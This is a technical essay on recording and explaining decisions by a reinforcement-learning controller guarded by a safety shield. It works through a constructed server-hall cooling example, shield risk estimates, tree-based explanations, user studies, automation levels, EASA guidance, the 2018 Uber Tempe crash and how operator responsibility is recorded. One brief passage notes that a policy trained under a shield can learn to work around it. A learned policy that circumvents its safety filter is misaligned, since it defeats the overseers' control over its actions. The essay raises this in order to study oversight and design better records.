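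To tell whether a safety mask changed the action, the system can run the policy again on the same state without the mask and store the result without executing it. The mask changed the action if the two choices differ, but not if they match, however many actions it removed. For a policy that chooses at random, the comparison should use the action probabilities from both runs, because two random draws can differ by chance.

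However, the unrestricted choice may tell the reader little if the policy always trained with the mask. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that removing unsafe actions effectively gives the agent a different decision problem, in which those actions don't exist. The policy would have no experience of "lower" in states like the one at 14:00, so its score for that action would be unreliable. The record should then state that "lower" was unavailable and make no claim about whether the policy would have chosen it. A policy that trained with replacements can also learn to work around the shield, so its proposals may not show what it would do without one.

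A mask also complicates the state evidence, because the inlet reading can affect the action through both the policy's preferences and the list of permitted actions. An analyst who changes the reading and lets the mask update will measure both effects together. To measure only the effect on the policy's preferences, the analyst has to keep the mask fixed.

### How a shield estimates risk

Rieder and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, build both the shield and its explanations from a world model. This is a Markov decision process that covers the parts of the environment relevant to safety. They define risk in two steps:

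risk(s, h) = the lowest probability, over all possible policies, of breaking the safety rule within h steps from state s

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum is over the states s′ that could follow action a, and P is the probability of each. An action is safe if its risk is no higher than a limit the user sets.

In the constructed example, each step lasts five minutes, so h is 6. The shield's model gives a 20% chance that the load will keep rising over the next step and an 80% chance that it will level off. After "lower", the remaining risk is 0.36 if the load rises and 0.01 if it levels off:

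0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.08

For "hold", the remaining risk with a rising load is only 0.11, which gives 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.03.

The "lowest probability" estimate assumes that the controller will take the safest available action at every later step. This strengthens the case for blocking "lower", because even the safest later actions leave a risk of 0.08. For "hold", the same assumption may understate the risk, since the policy is likely to try to save energy again five minutes later.

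*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with an example in which total risk must not exceed 0.1 over four steps. Taking one of the risky actions once stays within the limit, but taking it repeatedly does not. The shield permits the action at every step because the agent could always behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it every time will therefore exceed the limit without the shield ever intervening. The article mentions stricter designs that track earlier risks, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

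Readers can also misjudge a risk that covers only a short period. If the hall had a 3% risk of passing 27 °C in each of the 48 half-hours of a day, and these risks were independent, the chance of passing it at least once that day would be 77%. An operator's display should therefore always include the period, as in "3% in the next 30 minutes".

Rieder and colleagues use the risk of each action to sort states into four categories:

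| Category | Condition | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the limit | All actions |
| Critical | Some actions are within the limit and others exceed it | The actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the limit, but nothing has broken the rule yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The system has already broken the rule | No action |

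The state at 14:00 was critical. In a dangerous state, even the permitted action exceeds the limit, so describing it as "safe" would be false. Other designs use a fixed fallback in that situation, such as braking a car or landing a drone. The owner of a real server hall also needs a fallback for when the air has passed 27 °C.

### Explaining a block with three trees

Rieder and colleagues replace the shield's lookup table with trees on three levels, which a reader can consult one at a time to see why the shield blocked an action.

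1. The first-level tree sorts every state into one of the four categories. The software builds it in advance, and it has to classify every state in the model correctly.
2. A second-level tree covers the states that reached the same end point in the first tree. It shows which actions the shield permits in them and under what conditions.
3. The third-level tree shows what could happen after one particular blocked action.

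In an introductory example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first decision tree classifies the state as critical because the distance to the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is safe when the distance is below 5 metres. The third shows that keeping the speed would take the car to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

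The conditions in the first two trees can be simple limits on the inputs or quantities that a specialist defines. Rieder and colleagues suggest, for example, the gap between the current temperature and an overheating threshold. For the constructed controller, that gap was 1.6 °C at 14:00. An operator would grasp this faster than separate limits on temperature and load.

To build the third tree, the software assumes that the system takes the blocked action and then only the safest actions. It collects the most probable paths to a violation until their combined probability exceeds the limit, and merges paths that begin the same way.

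The demonstration uses Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses an icy grid without falling into holes. Each move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction, and the limit on the risk of ever falling in was 7.5%. At one position near a hole, the shield blocked a move north. The paths in the third tree had a combined probability of 8%, just over the limit.

The search stops once it has enough evidence, so the probability in such a tree is a lower bound on the full risk. In the constructed example, the paths with a rising load contribute 0.072 to the risk of "lower". That already exceeds 0.05, so the tree could leave out every path on which the load levels off. The record should store the full risk of 0.08 separately from the probability shown in the tree.

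The trees are much smaller than the shields they describe. The four highway versions below differ in number of lanes and whether the car can change its speed.

| Highway | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one ordinary tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
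| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. In the largest case, one ordinary tree reduces 232,216 entries to 555 nodes, and the first tree in the three-level design is about ten times smaller than that. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives slightly under 70 nodes for that first-level tree and an average of 36 for the second level. An average can also obscure one large tree. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one second-level tree had 81 nodes while the rest were small.

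Small trees also depend on good conditions. Rieder and colleagues report that one more specialised condition would drastically shrink the tree for the largest highway, but defining it requires domain knowledge. On Frozen Lake, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the grid and grew when holes covered 20%, because nearby holes made critical and dangerous states harder to tell apart.

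The paper measures explainability only by the number of nodes, and it has no user study to test whether operators understand the trees. A tree with 57 nodes may be easier to read than it sounds, because a reader follows a single path from top to bottom. Speed could also be a problem. A second-level tree for the largest highway took up to 3.6 seconds on average on a laptop, so an operator's console would need to have the trees ready in advance.

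### What to store about an intervention

| Field | Constructed example, 14:00 |
|---|---|
| Proposed and executed action | "Lower"; "hold" |
| Mechanism and replacement rule | Replacement after the choice, using the permitted action with the highest value |
| Safety rule | Inlet air must not pass 27 °C, with the name of whoever set this limit |
| Estimated risk of each action, and the period it covers | "Lower" 0.08, "hold" 0.03, "raise" 0.01, within 30 minutes |
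| Risk limit in force | 0.05 |
| Remaining options | "Hold" and "raise" |
| The shield's own evidence | The readings it used, with their source and age |
| Model version and assumptions | 20% chance that the load keeps rising; safest actions afterwards |

Every record should include the risk limit in force at the time, because the limit may change. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields that tighten the limit when the agent approaches unsafe regions and relax it as the agent becomes more proficient. An investigator who applied today's limit to an earlier decision could wrongly conclude that the shield had malfunctioned.

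The estimated future cost of safety violations depends on the assumption about later actions. Shefin and colleagues assume the ordinary policy stays in control, whereas Rieder and colleagues assume the safest possible behaviour. The first estimate would normally be higher for the same action, so a limit chosen for one shouldn't be reused for the other.

The shield's evidence needs its own timestamps because it may arrive late. Ordinary shields are designed on the assumption that the current state is known, so *Towards Responsible AI* extends them to handle delayed observations. If the constructed shield received a temperature reading five minutes late, it could permit an action that was no longer safe.

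The remaining options show how much the policy could still influence the action. At 14:00 it could choose between "hold" and "raise", so its preferences are part of the explanation. If the shield had left only "raise", those preferences would not have affected the final choice.

### Whether these explanations help people

Shefin and colleagues tested explanations that show when safety considerations determined an action. They summarise an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node stands for a group of similar states and gives estimates of future reward and risk, and each arrow stands for an action. They label each arrow "task decision" or "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group of states.

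A majority label can be wrong for a single decision. If the ordinary policy acted in seven out of ten similar states, the label would be "task decision" even for a state in which the safety policy took over. The researchers checked the labels over about 2,000 steps. The labels identified the right policy 59.2% of the time for an agent with one safety policy and 94.7% for an agent with another. The higher figure is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because the ordinary policy took most of the actions in that system and "task decision" was usually a good guess. The controller's software can record which policy acted each time, which is more reliable than inferring it from a graph.

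The risk estimates were also rough. The paper's introduction claims errors below 33.5%, but only one of the five agents in the results met that figure. The other four had errors of 43.1% to 62.8%.

Then 270 people watched an agent steer around obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. They answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. Each participant saw the reward and risk estimates alone, a graph without estimates or labels, or the full graph.

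| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Plain graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Full graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The unprotected agents had no safety policy and so no labels, which means only the last column can show whether the labels help. The difference in that column is small, and it is uncertain because the paper's separate results for the plain graph with the three protected agents average 64.5%, not 73.7%. When people had to pick the safer of two agents, 70% chose correctly with the full graph in one comparison, against 83% with the plain graph. A graph of overall behaviour seems to help people more than two numbers do, but the study gives little evidence that the labels help.

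In a smaller study, *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023), 26 people watched a robot learn to reach a goal on a grid. Each participant placed the obstacles and stated a preference, such as having the robot pass them clockwise. A shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. It also switched to the participant's preferred action if that action was safe and the robot's value estimate for it was at least as high as for the original action. Whenever the shield changed an action, the robot could explain why it had chosen one action over another.

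Every participant experienced four versions of the robot, which used ordinary learning alone or added preferences, explanations or both. They rated on seven-point scales how well they understood its movements, how well they could predict it, and whether it behaved as expected. Explanations alone did not significantly improve the ratings over ordinary learning. The version with both preferences and explanations scored highest, significantly above each of the others.

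Angelopoulos and colleagues suspect that people felt disregarded when the robot explained itself but ignored the preference they had just given. Operators might react the same way to a console that displays a reason for every blocked action but offers no way to question the limit, although a simple grid game can't establish that. The study also measured how well people felt they understood the robot, but it didn't test whether they could tell which actions the shield had changed.

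The robot's shield also shows why the record needs to include the rule behind each replacement. The shield changed some actions for safety and others to suit the user, so a reader who saw only "action replaced" could mistake a preference for a hazard. Because the shield picked safe substitutes at random, an explanation could cover why the robot avoided the original action but not why it took that particular substitute.

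### When the safety model is wrong

Rieder and colleagues set the permitted risk to zero in the highway environment, but a small number of crashes still occurred during shielded training in the three-lane version with variable speed. They attribute these crashes to a world model that wasn't completely accurate. Records from just before the crashes could have contained only permitted actions with an estimated risk of zero. An explanation should therefore present the risk as the model's estimate.

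In the constructed example, the calculated risks depend strongly on the model's value for p, the probability that the load keeps rising. The risk of "lower" is 0.01 + 0.35p, and the risk of "hold" is 0.01 + 0.10p. The shield used 20% for p.

| True probability that the load keeps rising | What the shield should have permitted |
|---|---|
| Up to about 11% | All three actions |
| Between about 11% and 40% | "Hold" and, with the same model, "raise" |
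| Above 40% | Not "hold", and "raise" only if it stays within the limit |

Blocking "lower" but permitting "hold" is therefore correct over quite a wide range, provided the other figures are right. With a stored range like this, an investigator can see which assumption to check and how far off it would have to be to make the decision wrong.

It is difficult to check the estimated risks against what happened later. A blocked action has no observed result, so the 0.08 for "lower" can't be compared with an outcome. The 0.03 for "hold" is the risk if the safest actions follow, and the policy may not have taken them, so more frequent overheating wouldn't by itself prove the model wrong. Predictions for a single step are easier to test. If the model repeatedly gave a 20% chance that the load would keep rising, the owner can count how often the load rose in those cases.

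Some observations show immediately that the model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank whose inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open. A meter reading of 3 litres per second would contradict the model, and their safety proof would no longer apply because it covers only environments that match the model. The log should flag any such observation, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

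A correct model doesn't help if the shield receives bad readings. If the inlet sensor read two degrees too low, the air at 14:00 was at 27.4 °C, and the hall had passed the limit while the shield still classified the state as critical and permitted "hold".

### Blocks that were not needed

To judge a block, it is better to check whether the true risk of the blocked action was within the risk limit when the shield made its decision than to look at the temperature afterwards. When the shield blocked "lower" at 14:00, it estimated that "lower" followed by the safest actions had a 92% chance of keeping the inlet air below 27 °C. Most blocks at this level of risk will look unnecessary afterwards, so a manager who sees that the air stayed below 27 °C might conclude that the shield had wasted energy.

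Some blocks look wrong to an operator because the shield accounts for later effects that the operator may not consider. The water tank holds 100 litres, but the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds to limit wear, and up to 6 litres could flow in during that time while none flows out. An operator who sees several litres of free space needs to know both the three-second rule and the worst-case flow to understand the block.

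The shield can block an action that would have been safe in the real tank. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to its model. Each action it blocks could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with that model. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres per second, the shield will block openings that could not have caused an overflow. With a more precise model, the shield would permit those openings without weakening the safety rule.

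Needless caution can measurably reduce reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a simulated drone delivered a package while wind sometimes pushed it off course. When the shield limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. An explanation based only on the drone's policy would omit the zero limit that caused this detour.

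Oh and colleagues prove that safety filtering need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach, provided that the filter leaves every safe action unchanged and the policy learns in an environment that includes the filter. An action is safe in this sense if the system can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. A lasting loss of performance can therefore mean that the filter is too strict or that the policy has not learned well enough.

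Repeated interventions can have a single cause. Oh and colleagues cite earlier findings that a policy unaware of its safety filter may keep attempting unsafe actions and trigger one override after another. If the constructed policy proposed "lower" every five minutes for an hour, the log would contain twelve blocks. They might all come from one warm spell and one questionable assumption, so they aren't independent signs of danger or of an overcautious filter.

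To find needless blocks, the owner can start with those that lost the most reward by the policy's estimates. The block at 14:00 lost only 1 point, the difference between −32 and −33. For blocks with larger losses, the owner can simulate the blocked action many times from the recorded state, followed by the safest actions, and count how often the air passes 27 °C. A result of 2% instead of 8% would suggest that the shield's model is too cautious. The simulator has to be built from separate evidence, such as measurements from the hall, because one built from the shield's model would reproduce the same error.

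## Stating what operators could do and what they did

At 09:00 in the constructed example, the shift operator cut the temperature limit from 28 °C to 27 °C, which her role allowed her to do. At 14:00 the shield applied the new limit and calculated the risk of "lower" as 0.08, above the permitted 0.05. Under the old limit, the risk would have been 0.02, and the controller would have lowered the cooling. The operator had 60 seconds at 14:00 to veto "hold", and she did not respond.

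The operator had the most influence on the action five hours before it, when she changed the limit. Phrases such as "the operator was in control" are too vague to express this. Someone who looks only at the last minute before the action might conclude that she played no part in it, or that she approved it.

### Authority, ability, action and responsibility

Authority is what a role is allowed to do under the site's rules. Ability is whether the person in that role had the information, controls and time to do it. Action is what the person did. Responsibility is who should answer for the result, and people usually decide this afterwards by weighing the other three against the law, contracts and what they can fairly expect of someone in the job.

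| | Where the evidence comes from | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Role descriptions, access rights | The operator may change the temperature limit and veto "hold", but may not disable the shield |
| Ability | Alert and display logs, other alarms at the time | She had 60 seconds, if the alert reached her screen at once |
| Action | Console log | She cut the limit at 09:00 and did not respond at 14:00 |
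| Responsibility | A later judgement by people | The record supplies facts for it and leaves the verdict open |

A person's authority to intervene often differs from their practical ability to do so. Only the site engineer may disable the constructed shield, and only with a second signature. The rules therefore allowed the block at 14:00 to be overruled, but the engineer would have had to hear about it, assess it and find a second person to sign, all within a minute. Conversely, a contractor with a key to the electrical cabinet may be able to switch the controller off without being authorized to.

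The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the approval of the other member of a human-machine team. By that definition, the controller also had authority at 14:00, because it needed nobody's approval to hold the cooling. The definition is useful for deciding how much a machine may do alone, but it doesn't cover whether a person had enough time or information to stop it.

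### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have long described the division of control between people and machines as a scale. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a well-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on controlling underwater machines remotely. The table paraphrases the version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

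| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
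| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The constructed controller was at level 6 at 14:00, so a proposed action would go ahead if the operator did not respond. At level 5, the action would not happen without a response. The two levels can look almost the same on a console because in both cases the screen shows a proposal and the system waits.

The main objection to a single scale of automation is that it doesn't show who controls which function. A system that collects and interprets all the data but leaves every decision to a person would be called "partly automated", and so would one that acts automatically on a person's interpretation of the data. The difference matters when something goes wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divide automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level.

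| Function | Who controls it in the constructed example |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors, meters and the software that processes their readings |
| Analysing information | The policy estimates action values, and the shield estimates risks |
| Deciding | The policy proposes, the shield blocks, and the operator may veto |
| Carrying out the action | The controller and the cooling equipment |

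This is more informative than "level 6", but it still has no obvious place for the 09:00 change. By cutting the limit, the operator restricted every later decision without taking part in any of them. The third row also lists three parties, and a single level for "deciding" would not show which of them stopped the cooling from falling. Levels are useful for comparing designs, but the record has to name who controlled each step to explain one decision.

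### EASA's levels and their limits

EASA based its own classification on the four functions. It published the classification in March 2024, in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning in aviation (EASA, 2024).

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the user in acquiring and analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decisions | Full |
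| 2A | Decides under the user's direction and acts automatically | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts automatically, with the user as a safeguard | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

At 2A, for example, a pilot can abandon a landing that the system has decided to continue. A 2B system might be a virtual co-pilot that shares goals with the human pilot and can redistribute tasks during the flight. At 3A, one person might oversee a fleet of drones and end a drone's flight when an alert warrants it.

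These levels are for aviation, but they can also be applied to the cooling controller. Level 2A fits if the operator actively monitors the controller and can veto everything it does. If she looks at the console only when an alert sounds, her role is closer to 3A. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. That is sensible for deciding how much safety evidence to demand, but a record of the level alone wouldn't show how closely anyone was watching at 14:00.

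Level 2A also covers systems that carry out a decision the user has made, so the label alone doesn't show who decided. EASA classifies only the parts of a system that use machine learning, so a shield without machine learning would fall outside the classification, even though the shield ruled out "lower".

The level is also static. EASA assigns it according to the system's highest capability and notes that automation levels, unlike this one, can change during operation. A controller that waited for approval in the morning and acted by itself in the afternoon would keep the same EASA level all day, so its record would still need to state the mode at the time of each decision.

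### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

The detailed guidance in Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. It excludes reinforcement learning and any model that continues to learn in service, so a learned cooling policy would be outside its scope even if it were used on an aircraft.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. Its announcement (EASA, 2026) describes three additions: reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention policies that continue to learn during operation. According to an unsigned essay, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new text on Level 3 distinguishes remote oversight, in which a person steps in after an alert, from delegated oversight, in which an independent system takes over monitoring. This secondhand account is a weak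 basis for a design decision, but delegated oversight would clearly complicate a record, because "overseen" could then mean overseen by a person or by another machine.

Proposed Issue 03 is not final. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) still called it "proposed" in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. It isn't binding either, because EASA uses concept papers to prepare for later rules.

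The formal rules on these subjects are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, for Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The comment period ended in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A team building a record today can use Issue 02 for ideas about operators' needs, but it shouldn't claim compliance with Issue 03.

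### What an operator can read in 60 seconds

An operator who can't understand an alert before the deadline can't use their authority to act on it. According to Issue 02, an explanation given during operation should be valid, help the user judge whether the action is appropriate, and let them request more detail. The designer also has to decide in advance when the explanation will appear.

When to explain an action depends on the action. EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers an aircraft's landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, it sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would give one afterwards. EASA also counts what users learned in training as a form of explainability, which it calls "latent explainability". An operator who already knows that the shield replaces a blocked action with the best permitted one doesn't need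 to read that rule during operation.

EASA also suggests adapting the amount of detail to the user's expertise, the situation and the user's trust in the system. Adapting it to trust is questionable, because users whose trust is misplaced may accept a shorter explanation even though they most need the missing detail.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. As one way to divide up the detail, the team adapted a six-level scheme from military information systems, in which even the shortest summary takes about ten seconds to absorb. After talking to air traffic controllers, they reduced it to four levels with shorter reading times.

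| Reading time | Runway assistant | Equivalent for the cooling controller |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Expected traffic | Inlet 25.4 °C; load 820 kW and rising |
| Under 10 seconds | The change in order and its main reason | "Hold", because "lower" has an 8% risk of passing 27 °C within 30 minutes and the limit is 5% |
| Under 1 minute | The full data behind the change | The risks and reward components of all three actions |
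| 1 to 5 minutes, after the work | A log of all changes, for review and the next shift | All blocked actions, changed limits and unanswered alerts |

Reading the third level could take the operator's entire 60 seconds, so the operator would have to base any veto on the second level. That sentence therefore needs the most care. The runway assistant's designers tried several versions of the main reason and chose the simplest, the time at which the aircraft should use the runway. The reading times are design targets that Venditti and colleagues had tested only in early sessions with simple prototypes, so the owner of a server hall should time its own operators.

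The number of alerts also affects an operator's ability to intervene. If each five-minute step opened a 60-second veto window, the operator would face 12 windows an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. Studying each one for the full minute would take a fifth of her working time. Most windows would pass without an answer, so silence at 14:00 would be normal.

### The fields to record

| Field | Constructed example, 14:00 |
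|---|---|
| Role | Shift operator, with the identity of the person on duty |
| Scope | May change the temperature limit and veto "hold" |
| Limits | Must choose among the actions the shield permits |
| Response time | 60 seconds, with the time the alert appeared on screen |
| Default if nobody answers | The controller carries out "hold" |
| Current mode | Automatic, with a veto; also the mode shown on the console |
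| Handovers | None recorded since the 09:00 change |
| Who may disable the shield | The site engineer, with a second signature |

The software should measure response time from the moment the alert appears. If the design allows 60 seconds for a response but the console displays the alert 40 seconds after the controller sends it, the operator has only 20 seconds to respond.

Someone needs to be responsible for the default that the controller acts when nobody answers. Whoever chose it, probably long before this shift, had more influence than the operator over what would happen if nobody answered. The same is true of whoever set the length of the response window. The record can store the names of the people who approved both settings and the dates of approval.

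Handovers matter because settings stay in force after the operator who changed them leaves. Suppose a colleague had replaced the operator at noon. Unless someone told him about the 09:00 change, he would not have known why the shield blocked an action that it would have permitted the day before. The record should therefore link each decision to the settings in force and to whoever last changed them. It should also include handovers between machines, such as a switch to a backup controller.

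EASA wants recording to start automatically, no later than the system itself. The recording should capture enough for investigators to reconstruct how the user and the system interacted before an accident, and to tell when communication between the two had degraded. This may require voice recordings or even images of what the user did at the workstation. These recordings could help an operator prove that an alert never appeared, but they are also surveillance. A site that collects them should decide who may see them, and for what purpose, before an accident happens.

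### Approval, edit, veto, late response and silence

| Response | Example | What to record | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator confirms "hold" | Who confirmed it, when, and what the screen showed | Assuming that she approved reasons she never saw |
| Edit | She changes "hold" to "raise" | The original action and her replacement | Treating the new action as the policy's choice |
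| Veto | She rejects "hold" in time | The time, and what the controller did instead | Assuming that a veto brought back "lower" |
| Late response | Her veto arrives after 70 seconds | The deadline, the delay, and any effect it had | Counting it as a veto in time, or as silence |
| Silence | No answer within 60 seconds | The default, and whether the alert appeared | Writing "approved" |

Only the first of these is approval, because an operator can be silent for reasons other than agreement. Display logs can rule out some of those reasons, for example by showing that the alert was on the screen and no other alarm was active, but they can't establish that the operator agreed.

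The possible effect of a veto matters just as much. The shield had ruled out "lower", so rejecting "hold" would have left only "raise", which used more energy. This is relevant because a manager who wanted to save energy might complain that the operator could have stopped the controller from holding the cooling.

She would have needed to restore the 28 °C limit to make "lower" possible. Being allowed to tighten the limit doesn't mean she was allowed to relax it, because a site may reasonably control the two separately. The scope field should state whether she could do each.

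If the limit had been 28 °C at 14:00 and the readings had been the same, the shield would have permitted "lower" and the controller would have carried it out. It's harder to tell what would have happened if the operator had never changed the limit at 09:00, because the shield might have allowed more reductions during the morning, which would have left the hall warmer by 14:00 and made "lower" riskier.

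An accurate summary for the manager would be: "At 09:00 the shift operator cut the temperature limit from 28 to 27 °C, as her role allows. At 14:00 the shield blocked 'lower' under the new limit. The operator had 60 seconds to veto 'hold'. The controller received no response and held the cooling by default."

### When the operator mistakes the mode

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that a machine is in one mode while it is in another. The person then takes actions that suit the mode they believe is active. In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus descended into a mountain near Strasbourg. One explanation French investigators considered was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent.

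The constructed controller could cause a less noticeable version of this. Suppose it can either wait for approval, as at level 5, or act unless someone objects, as at level 6. An operator who believes it is waiting for approval may ignore a proposal she dislikes, expecting nothing to happen. At 14:00 the hall's behaviour would not have shown her which mode the controller was in, because "hold" leaves the cooling as it is. If she was wrong, she might find out only when she ignored a proposal to raise or lower the cooling and the controller went ahead.

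The record needs both the actual mode and the mode shown on the console. If they differ, the display was wrong, but even if they match, the operator may have misread or forgotten the mode, especially if the software changed it without asking her. The time and cause of the last mode change help an investigator judge how likely that is.

### A warning that came too late in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator behind the wheel had the authority and the controls to brake or steer at any time.

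The automated system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her, for instance between a vehicle and a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. At about the moment the car struck the woman, the operator took hold of the steering wheel, which switched off the automation.

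A fifth of a second is too short for anyone to understand a warning and prevent a crash, so the system's alert alone would have left the operator with the authority to intervene but not the ability. However, she could also see the road through the windscreen. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, which is a known danger when people watch automation that rarely fails.

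A record of this crash would therefore have to distinguish what the sensors detected 5.6 seconds before impact from what the system told the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. It would also need evidence of what she could see. A log entry such as "operator in manual control at impact" might be technically correct, but it would hide the fact that the automation had driven the car until the last instant.

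Unlike a driver looking through a windscreen, the server-hall operator was in a control room and could not see the inlet air warming. Her ability to judge "hold" therefore depended much more on the console. If the alert was late or unclear, nothing else may have prompted her to look.

### Operator control in Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes operators' control over an AI cooling system. An earlier version had only recommended actions, which operators carried out. The new version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and selected those that saved energy within safety constraints.

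According to DeepMind, the AI system checks each action against constraints that the data centre's operators have defined, and the local control system checks it again before carrying it out. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. DeepMind says the operators are always in control.

The account mainly establishes that operators have the authority to set boundaries and override the policy. Setting boundaries gives them real influence, as the 09:00 change shows, and they can do it without a deadline. Whether they could have stopped a particular action in time would depend on what their screens showed, how soon, and how many other things they were watching. The account gives no figures on how often operators stepped in, and it is the developer's own description of its product. A buyer offered similar assurances could ask for the log of one override,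 from the alert to the moment the backup rules took over.

### Records that shift the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. The name compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A decision record can contribute to this even if every statement in it is true. For example, "The operator did not intervene" is true of 14:00, but by itself it suggests that she should have, and it leaves out the people who chose the 60-second window, the default and the wording of the alert.

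The dispute over aviation rules involves the same problem. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people should make all the decisions, oversee the AI fully and always answer for the outcome. This protects pilots' authority, but it could leave them answering for decisions they had no realistic chance to change. Issue 02 keeps the user accountable at Level 2, and EASA acknowledges that Level 3 will require new thinking about accountability. In its September paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

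That question also applies to a single decision. Given what the screen showed and the time that remained, could a competent person in this role have understood the problem and done something useful about it? If not, any statement that the operator "did not intervene" should include the reason. This holds even if the operator had a right to override, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but nobody could have used it in time.

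EASA notes that an official safety investigation aims to prevent accidents rather than to establish the responsibility of individuals. But courts and employers may use the same logs to establish responsibility, so the entries need to be fair to the operator from the start. One safeguard is to let the operator add her own account, stored separately from the automatic entries so that nobody confuses her memory with a measurement.

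A fair record should not excuse her in advance. Suppose the logs showed a clear alert within a second, the correct mode on the screen, no other alarms and an operator at her desk. She could then have responded, and it would be reasonable to ask why she didn't. She might answer that she read the alert, agreed with "hold" and saw no need to press anything. The record could include that as her explanation, but the entry for 14:00 would still be "no response".

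## Keeping explanations valid while the policy changes

In the constructed example, the cooling controller keeps learning for a week after the 14:00 decision, and its developers add a penalty for proposing actions that the shield blocks. The manager then asks why the controller held the cooling that afternoon. A tool that runs the current policy on the stored readings will report that the policy proposed "hold" and the shield had nothing to block. This is true of the current policy, but last week's policy proposed "lower". The output looks normal, so the manager cannot tell that it is wrong.

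The policy is only one of the parts that can change between a decision and its explanation.

| Part | Constructed change | Error if the explanation uses the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A week of further learning | "Hold" appears to have been the proposal |
| Reward components and weights | A new penalty for blocked proposals | The explanation cites a penalty that did not exist at 14:00 |
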